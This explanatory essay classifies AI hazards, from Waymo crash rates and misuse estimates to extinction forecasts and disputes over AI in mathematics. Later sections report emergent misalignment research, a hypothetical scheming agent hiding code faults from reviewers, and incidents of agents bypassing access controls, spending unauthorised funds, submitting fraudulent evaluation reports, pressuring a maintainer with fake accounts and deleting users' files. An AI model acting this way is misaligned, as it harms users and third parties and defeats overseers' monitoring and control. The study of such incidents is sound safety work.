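Driverless car crashes have the best statistics of any AI hazard, because American operators must report them and one company, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Assessors have much less data for estimating how often people will use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. For a catastrophic loss of human control over AI, they have only arguments and opinions. People can name the harm in each case, so the cases differ mainly in how well anyone can justify a probability.

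### Counted crashes on familiar roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
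| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. With that many cases, chance has little effect on the estimate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo's rate is roughly 0.58 to 0.78. The last row is based on only about three crashes, against an expected 58, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

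Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes for its cars would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The reduction also varies by type of crash, from 96 per cent for crashes at intersections to 48 per cent for rear-end crashes.

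An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer that caused injury. The reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. An insurer pricing cover in San Francisco should therefore not rely on the national average. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are in them.

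An insurer can still calculate the odds of a crash, because the harms are familiar, the cases are numerous, and two organisations with different methods agree that the cars crash less often. Injury crashes on ordinary streets in these cities are therefore a case of risk in Stirling's sense.

### Where the crash statistics stop

Both comparisons leave out freeways, which account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes the problems that followed. In May 2026 cars entered construction zones, and Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get around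 highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" on 11 November and barred it, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, but this offers limited reassurance. When something has never happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. If the cars had passed 300 closures without hitting a worker, the chance of hitting one could still be as high as one in a hundred per closure. The 271 million miles don't help to estimate this risk, because hardly any of them involved a closed freeway lane.

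The chance that a Waymo car hits a road worker is therefore a case of strict uncertainty, although the chance that one crashes on a city street is a case of risk. The regulator could act without a probability because it had seen the same error return after a repair. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles, including those on city streets, were driven by versions no longer in use. The insurer's figures on burst pipes had a similar problem, since they hold only while householders go on heating their homes. An assessor can still use the crash rates, but should check whether those for the most recent months are similar to earlier ones, and restart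 the count after a major change.

### Building a figure for misuse

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Someone might use one to shut down a hospital's computers or to help make a biological weapon. Both outcomes are easy to name, but assessors cannot look up how often they happen, as they can for car crashes.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to produce one. They start from an exercise that the American government runs for terrorism insurance, in which insurers estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. The insurers work out the damage to property, the lost business and the medical bills of workers in the area. Carpenter and colleagues would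 extend this to AI, and add probabilities:

1. A team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures, and everyone repeats the process as knowledge changes.

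The simplest model they use to combine the estimates comes from insurance. Attacks arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a random loss that doesn't depend on the others. If *N*(*t*) is the number of attacks in *t* years and *Z*<sub>i</sub> is the loss from attack *i*, the total loss is:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Z*<sub>N(t)</sub>

Suppose two underwriters read the same scenario, where a criminal uses an AI model to disable a group of hospitals. The average total loss is the yearly rate of attacks multiplied by the number of years and the average loss per attack. The figures below are invented and assume losses follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and very large ones are rare.

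| | First underwriter | Second underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Input: attacks per year | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Input: average loss per attack | £50 million | £200 million |
| Output: average loss over ten years | £50 million | £800 million |
| Output: standard deviation of that loss | £71 million | £566 million |
| Output: chance of no attack in ten years | 37% | 2% |

Even if the first underwriter is exactly right, the loss over ten years will often be far from £50 million, and it has a 37 per cent chance of being zero. An insurer can hold reserves to prepare for that spread. The sixteenfold gap between the two averages is a different problem, because it comes from the underwriters' disagreement. Reporting a single average of £425 million would conceal that disagreement.

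Ten years without an incident would be strong evidence for the first underwriter only if the rate stayed constant, and AI models change in months. Carpenter and colleagues extend their model to risks that emerge or grow over time, but this requires estimating how fast the risks grow, which is even harder.

Expert estimates vary more widely for biological misuse, because an attacker has to succeed at several steps and disagreements about each step multiply. If an attack needs five steps, an expert who gives each one an 80 per cent chance puts the whole attack at 33 per cent. A colleague who gives each step half that chance puts the whole attack at 1 per cent, which is lower by a factor of 32.

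Experiments can narrow some of these inputs. In a 2024 RAND study, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to how viable their plans were. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found another way to use the model. The result also applies only to the models of that time, so an assessor who put it into a calculation in late 2026 would be wrongly judging newer models by how older ones performed.

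Carpenter and colleagues argue that their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than past events alone. This is a low standard, because past events alone imply a loss of zero for every kind of attack that hasn't happened yet. Zero is certainly wrong, but if the true chance of an attack is one in a thousand, an underwriter's estimate of one in twenty is further off.

Detail in the scenarios can help an underwriter notice a very unlikely step, which keeps alarming stories in check, but it also tends to make stories more believable. Having the underwriters work independently of the writers guards against this, provided the detail doesn't sway the underwriters too. The scenarios must also not overlap. Adding the losses from an attack on hospitals to those from an attack on a power grid that disables the same hospitals would count some losses twice. The total covers only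 what the writers imagined, so it leaves out whatever remains under ignorance.

Cyberattacks are closer to Stirling's category of risk than biological attacks, because they are common enough for insurers to have claims data. For both, the hazard that AI adds is a case of strict uncertainty.

### Do capability thresholds need a probability?

AI companies mostly avoid such calculations. They assess what a model can do and set required responses based on its capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

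Staff can apply such a threshold without estimating how many criminals will try to misuse the model. It resembles the filters that Renn and colleagues designed for chemicals, which also work before anyone knows what the harm is.

Measuring a capability is still uncertain, since a model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company announced a two-week pause in some of its training without waiting for proof, which is precaution in Stirling's sense.

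Deciding that the safeguards are good enough is harder without a probability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. If the group calls that risk acceptable, it has some view of how often the safeguards will fail, even if nobody writes down a figure.

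The European Union's AI Act also assigns levels of risk without first estimating probabilities. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes how it sorts AI systems by use, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure. From December 2027, companies that make "high-risk" systems will have to estimate how likely various harms are. Fry objects that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties whose probability and impact nobody can calculate. Companies may therefore have to give estimates where none is justified.

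### What a safety case has to show

Waymo uses a safety case, rather than its crash statistics, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it, and engineers have long written such cases for other dangerous systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents, and ideally full safety cases, before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning continues. The company admitted that it would be difficult to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

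OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides risk management by stage. During research, the company tries to contain models in isolated computer environments. When its own staff use a model, it relies on tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring. At public release, it adds protection against misuse. It requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, described a fictional company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The danger they consider is scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The company might argue that its reviewers would catch any dangerous code.

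A company can make that argument entirely in words, but it needs numbers to show how strong the argument is. Suppose testers plant 500 faults and the reviewers find them all. By the same rule as for the freeway closures, the reviewers could still be missing up to 0.6 per cent of faults. At that rate, a scheming agent that planted 100 faults a year would have a 45 per cent chance of getting at least one past them. The chance could be higher still if the agent's faults were harder to find than the testers'. A safety case that said only that reviewers caught every planted fault would be true but would leave a manager far too confident.

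A safety case can therefore be valid without a probability. But if the manager wants to know whether the danger is small enough to accept, somebody has to estimate the probability or explain why it doesn't matter, for example because the robots physically cannot move fast enough to hurt anyone.

Barrett and colleagues found that the evidence available for a safety case changes as uncertainty grows, from direct measurements when people understand a system well to only structural and theoretical arguments when they understand it least. They also warn that companies now use AI to write safety cases, which can look coherent without anybody understanding them. They suggest testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would follow if part of it failed, but they have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

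### Estimates of losing control

The extreme case they chose was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book concludes that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI far more capable than people, the AI will escape human control and kill everyone. Other people who have studied the question give very different answers.

The best-known comparison is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' views did not converge. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers answered a similar question.

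| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |

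These figures measure different things. Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen if somebody builds such an AI, while the others also allow for the chance that nobody does. "Disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone survives but people no longer decide anything important. A terrorist could also use an AI to kill a tenth of humanity without the AI escaping human control.

Wording also affects the answers. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered a narrower question, which covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median estimate was higher, at 10 per cent. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so at least part of these estimates reflects how the researchers understood the question.

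The specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of about eight. The two flood models in the example differed by a factor of five, which was enough to make the flood a case of strict uncertainty. Losing control of AI is a clearer case, because forecasters have no past instances to check their estimates against, as hydrologists do with floods.

### How good are AI forecasters?

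One way to choose between the groups is to trust whichever has forecast AI better so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. The 2022 tournament fits this pattern. Its superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in about 2035, and its specialists expected this in about 2030. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

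AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous website that tracks prominent public predictions about AI, appears to give the opposite result. By September it had settled five predictions, and only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five predictions are a very small sample, and these were chosen for their prominence. The two scores also measure different things. Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Under a strict deadline, a prediction that comes true a few months late counts as a miss.

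Todd's evidence is better, but many of the forecasts he scored depend on the overall pace of AI. Someone who misjudged that pace would get twenty such questions wrong in the same direction, so the twenty errors would be little more evidence than a single error.

### Why a good record on progress is not enough

The chance of a catastrophe depends on at least two things: whether somebody builds an AI capable of causing one, and what happens if they do. Records like Todd's test only the first. In an invented example, a superforecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that such an AI will exist by 2100 and a 2 per cent chance that it would then cause human extinction, which together make 0.4 per cent. A specialist gives 75 per cent and 4 per cent, which make 3 per cent. If the superforecaster admits to having underestimated the pace of AI progress and adopts the specialist's 75 per cent, the result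 rises to 1.5 per cent. The record on progress is a good reason to nearly quadruple the lower estimate, but the specialist's is still twice as high because the two disagree about how likely such an AI would be to cause extinction, which AI results at Olympiads can't settle.

Waiting will not settle the disagreement either, because nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival to 2100 would only slightly favour the superforecaster. The superforecaster gave survival a 99.6 per cent chance and the specialist gave it 97 per cent. If humanity survives, someone who trusted the two equally at the start would, by Bayes's rule, put the chance that the superforecaster was right at only 50.7 per cent.

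Researchers could test forecasters on the second part indirectly, by asking them to predict how often AI agents will get around their controls next year, or whether a new training method will reduce deception, and then checking the results. Skill at such questions would be more relevant than skill at predicting benchmark scores. But an agent that evades a monitor is still far from one that defeats every attempt to stop it.

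### Should these probabilities guide policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They wrote that there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory from which to derive a figure. Forecasters' personal judgements are not an adequate substitute, because nobody can measure skill at predicting such rare events. A government that quotes "3 per cent" presents a guess as if it were a measurement, and Stirling makes the same complaint about expert committees.

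Bayesians would again reply that refusing to state a probability only hides it. Suppose a government could delay a new model at a cost of £10 billion, and values avoiding a catastrophe at £10 trillion. Judged only by expected gains and losses, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A minister who allows the release "because the probability is unknown" is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that.

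Both sides are partly right, and a government can use the threshold to act on the reply without ignoring the objection. If advisers agreed that the delay would remove a tenth of the danger, the tournament's superforecasters would expect a reduction of 0.038 percentage points and its specialists 0.3, so they would give opposite advice. If the delay cost only £1 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.01 and both groups would favour it, while at £100 billion neither would. The difference between the two groups' estimates therefore affects the decision only if the delay costs between about £4 billion and £30 billion.

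Advisers can report those limits without endorsing either probability, but they would also have to report that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a far higher price. The calculation still assumes that a delay removes a tenth of the danger, and there is even less evidence for that than for the danger itself. A company seeking permission to release its model should have to defend its own figure for that reduction, since it knows what it would do with the extra time.

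## AI hazards that are disputed or unforeseen

Few people dispute that car crashes, cyberattacks and human extinction are harms. But people disagree about whether some of the effects AI has already had are bad, and a few of these effects surprised even AI safety researchers.

### A dispute about solved problems

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal declared that AI companies were damaging mathematics by using its famous problems as benchmarks. The declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Tao, one of the signatories, published the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call problem-solving only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, mathematicians usually had to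 find new ideas to solve a famous problem, and then spent years simplifying and teaching those ideas. When a company rushes out an answer without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, mathematicians get the theorem but may lose the new ideas and the work of simplifying and teaching them.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that mathematicians differ in whether they seek understanding to solve problems or solve problems to gain understanding. He did not want to tell those who lean towards problem-solving, including himself, that their temperament was wrong.

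*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, sees no loss if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees with the signatories that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have long rewarded people for publishing papers. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), expects a similar change in his own field. He finds the prospect disturbing, partly because his status depends on present ways of thinking, but still expects enormous benefits.

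These people agree about what happened but disagree about its value, so this is a case of ambiguity. Their views also lead to different responses. Nguyen sees little to remedy. If the harm is lost understanding, companies could hold back a proof until they can publish a readable explanation. If academic rewards are at fault, universities should change how they hire.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. This shows that many share the concern, but it does not settle the question. People who might benefit from the theorems, such as engineers, had little reason to sign or to organise a reply.

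The declaration also predicts that producing answers faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. This prediction is a case of strict uncertainty. Universities could track how many students finish doctorates and how often mathematicians reuse ideas from AI proofs. But even with perfect figures, Nguyen and the signatories could disagree about the worth of a theorem nobody understands.

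### Companions for the young

Many teenagers talk to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Everyone agrees that it is harmful for a chatbot to encourage a child to self-harm, and the question is how often it happens. People disagree more about how ordinary companions affect a child's social life.

A survey might find that children who use AI companions are lonelier than others, but it would not show whether the companions made them lonely or lonely children sought them out. A trial could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose researchers gave companions to a randomly chosen half of a group of lonely 14-year-olds, and found a year later that these children felt less lonely but spent three hours a week less with other children. One parent might be relieved, while another might think that the child had missed the practice that friendship requires. The children might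 disagree with both. The trial would answer the factual question, but people could still disagree about whether the comfort was worth the lost hours.

Fry points out that regulators who sort AI systems by risk must first decide who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, and argues that the results tend to favour groups whose interests already dominate. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A worker could object to such a system even if it were always right, so regulators could not use its error rate alone to decide whether to ban it.

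### Normal technology or superintelligence?

People who disagree about AI as a whole often frame it differently, and so look for different harms. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe AI systems that take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years.

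| | Normal technology | Approaching superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace | How quickly organisations adopt AI | How quickly AI can improve AI |
| Harms that come first | Accidents, misuse, inequality, concentrated power | Loss of human control, or a small group using AI to seize power |
| Typical remedies | Stronger defences throughout society; competition between companies | Tight security, limits on development, readiness to stop |
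| Powerful models that anyone can download | Often useful, because more people can study them and build defences | Dangerous, because nobody can recall them |

The last row shows why the choice of framing matters. One side thinks a government that restricts downloadable models is reducing the danger, while the other thinks it is leaving everyone dependent on a few companies. Adding up the benefits and harms will not resolve this disagreement, because one side counts the same effect as a benefit that the other counts as a harm.

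Part of the disagreement is factual. The solved problems in mathematics show how fast AI's abilities have grown, but Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable depends more on how quickly people use those abilities. Evidence that AI could run a laboratory's research with little human help would weaken their case more than the mathematics does, because slow adoption elsewhere would then do little to slow progress.

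The two sides agree on some remedies. In November 2025, members of both sides wrote a joint article supporting transparency and auditing. A minister could begin with these measures without deciding which side is right.

### Six thousand examples of bad code

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When they asked it about other subjects, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

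Two comparisons helped to identify the cause. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not show the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself. Other teams have found the effect in models of different families and sizes, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

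Before publishing the original emergent misalignment result, the team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real ones highly surprising. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also calls the original result "a surprising observation", but this is weaker evidence that it was unexpected, because people may say that about any striking paper.

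People already knew that a model could give harmful advice, but they had not foreseen that fine-tuning it on flawed code could cause this. An assessor checking the fine-tuned model in 2024 would have tested its code, but would have had no reason to ask it about unrelated subjects such as dictators. Stirling counts BSE as ignorance because the way it caused harm was unexpected, and emergent misalignment qualifies for the same reason.

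It has since moved to strict uncertainty, because researchers know what to look for but cannot reliably predict which training data will cause it. They also disagree about why it happens. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, while the 2026 persona study points to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the pattern matters, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the wider question as open.

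That study also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give directly harmful recommendations. Its test compares eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning. This is much better than checking only the code, but it could still miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

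By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents took unauthorised actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

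Outside researchers had already discovered another episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not told the public about it.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July 2026, when it tested an Anthropic model's hacking skills with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

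People had predicted much of this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. Its *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) records that the two organisations had seen models deceive testers a year before the fraudulent reports. Its *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) covers a warning from December that new models might help people break into computer systems. The warning did not cover agents using this skill unasked during routine research. OpenAI had again given warning before one of its models deleted users' files and databases in July 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

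Whether an event counts as foreseen depends on how specifically someone describes it. Nobody predicted that agents would fill a disused German wiki, but plenty of people predicted that AI would do things its makers did not want. A more useful test is whether the prediction would have led someone to adopt a precaution that worked. Cutting off live internet access would have protected the wiki, the hospital data and the software project, whichever site an agent chose. OpenAI has since cut off this access during training and evaluation. These incidents were therefore mostly cases of strict uncertainty, unlike emergent misalignment before 2025.

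The four cases OpenAI added in October all happened in June, but it did not learn of three of them until August or September. Better monitoring can fix this kind of ignorance, because the evidence already exists.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that training rewarded some agents for cheating. If a scoring program does not detect a cheat, it rewards the cheat, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. If he is right, companies should expect more cheating even though they cannot list the forms it will take.

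### Can imagined scenarios reduce ignorance?

Carpenter and colleagues designed "dark speculation", in which writers imagine AI catastrophes and insurance underwriters price them, partly to deal with harms that nobody has thought of. They call this problem "deep ambiguity", but in Stirling's terms it is ignorance. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves a catastrophe out of the last group.

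Suppose past kinds of incident cost £5 million a year on average. The scenario writers then imagine a £200 million attack that the underwriters expect once in twenty years, which adds £10 million a year. In the simplest version of the model, an analyst who does not use scenarios still has some chance, say 30 per cent, of thinking of the attack. This analyst's estimate averages £8 million a year, against £15 million with the scenario. If harms that nobody has imagined will cost another £50 million a year, the true figure is £65 million and both estimates are far too low.

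Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who write many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate how much they have not foreseen. Dark speculation can turn some ignorance into strict uncertainty, but it cannot measure the ignorance that is left.

A method that ecologists use to count animals could roughly indicate how many AI hazards remain unforeseen. Suppose two teams each write 40 hazard scenarios without consulting each other. If 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 30, or about 53, and the teams have found 50 of them. If only 8 appear on both, the estimated total is 200 and the teams have found 72. This works only if the teams think independently. Two teams of refrigerator engineers in 1965 would have produced very similar lists that both omitted damage to the ozone layer, so the method would have underestimated how many hazards they had missed.

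Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a misaligned AI system could learn from published scenarios what people are prepared to detect, and then do something else, so they recommend keeping some scenarios private. That would make it harder for outsiders to challenge the scenarios, and allowing such challenges is one of the main benefits of Stirling's plural advice.

Scenarios probably help most with ignorance when they lead to precautions that work against many kinds of harm. For example, a company that imagines an AI agent deleting its customers' files will keep backups, which also protect the files against a fire or a failure that nobody imagined.

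### What companies do now

Reporting incidents is a form of monitoring, which Stirling recommends under ignorance. In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such cases, as quoted by Gizmodo. Later that month, the company introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports OpenAI published under its new rules.

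These reports are voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered such events. Operators of driverless cars, by contrast, must report their crashes. Assessors also cannot calculate an incident rate from OpenAI's 19 cases, because they don't know how many tasks its agents attempted or how many incidents OpenAI missed.

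Monitoring may also become harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in this written reasoning the agents behind the hospital data and the cryptocurrency payment questioned whether their actions were ethical or permitted. Fortune reports that OpenAI found that the written reasoning of a newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

Outside assessors give companies a second source of knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let some assessors work inside the company and publish their findings, though each company can remove certain confidential details. The researchers who found the wiki posts had no such access and worked from the site's public edit history. People outside a company can't see the private records that assessors inside it can, but they may notice effects that nobody inside thought to look for.

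Barrett and colleagues suggest a check that takes less effort. Before approving a system, the person responsible would list what they do not understand about it, say whether that matters, and note anything that makes them uneasy. The list would not reveal an unknown hazard, but a long one would be a good reason to start with a small trial.

OpenAI can also halt a job while it is running, and it paused some of its training twice in 2026. This limits further damage, but it cannot recover data or money that an agent has already copied or spent. A pause, like the council's delay over its meadow, does little good unless the company learns something in the meantime.

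Diversity has received less attention. Suppose an AI grader misses one serious violation in ten. Adding a second grader that makes independent mistakes would reduce this to one in a hundred, but adding a copy of the first would leave it at one in ten, because the copy would miss the same violations. Using models from several companies may help less than expected, because emergent misalignment occurs across model families. Checks that do not depend on a language model, such as fixed limits on spending or access, are less likely to fail for the same reason as the graders.

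Reversibility and diversity can also conflict. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. But downloadable models give people more alternatives if one company's model has a hidden fault. Stirling recommends both reversibility and diversity, and his matrix does not rank them.

### Where each AI hazard belongs

The placements below are inferred from the evidence, one aspect of each hazard at a time, and are not Stirling's own.

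| Hazard, by aspect | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes by Waymo cars on city streets | Risk | Many cases, and two studies agree on the direction; major software changes could alter the rate |
| A Waymo car hitting a road worker | Strict uncertainty | Agreed harm, but too little experience of closed lanes |
| Cyberattacks with AI help | Strict uncertainty | Insurers have data on attacks, but not on how much AI adds |
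| Biological attacks with AI help | Strict uncertainty | Experts disagree about several steps, and the disagreements multiply |
| A coding agent that hides faults on purpose | Strict uncertainty | Its faults may be harder to find than the ones testers plant |
| Human extinction through loss of control | Strict uncertainty | No past cases, and the median estimates of two expert groups differ by a factor of eight |
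| People survive but no longer make important decisions | Strict uncertainty and ambiguity | Unknown odds, and people may disagree about which decisions they should keep |
| AI that infers workers' emotions | Ambiguity | Better accuracy would not answer the objection |
| Fewer people learning to do mathematics | Strict uncertainty | Universities can measure it, but the change is too recent |
| Proofs that nobody understands | Ambiguity | Mathematicians accept the same facts and value them differently |
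| A chatbot encouraging self-harm | Strict uncertainty | Agreed harm, but changing models and no settled rate |
| An AI companion taking the place of friends | Ambiguity, and strict uncertainty about the size of the effect | A trial could measure the lost time but not its value |
| Public release of powerful downloadable models | Ambiguity and strict uncertainty | The same release is a danger in one framing and a defence in another, and its effects are hard to predict |
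| Emergent misalignment before 2025 | Ignorance | Testers had no reason to connect flawed code with unrelated harmful advice |
| Emergent misalignment now | Strict uncertainty | Researchers know the effect but cannot reliably predict which data will cause it |
| Agents bypassing controls or deleting files | Strict uncertainty | People had given warning, but nobody knows the rate |
| Harms from future models that nobody has listed | Ignorance | New abilities, late discovery of past incidents and less revealing records of reasoning all suggest gaps |
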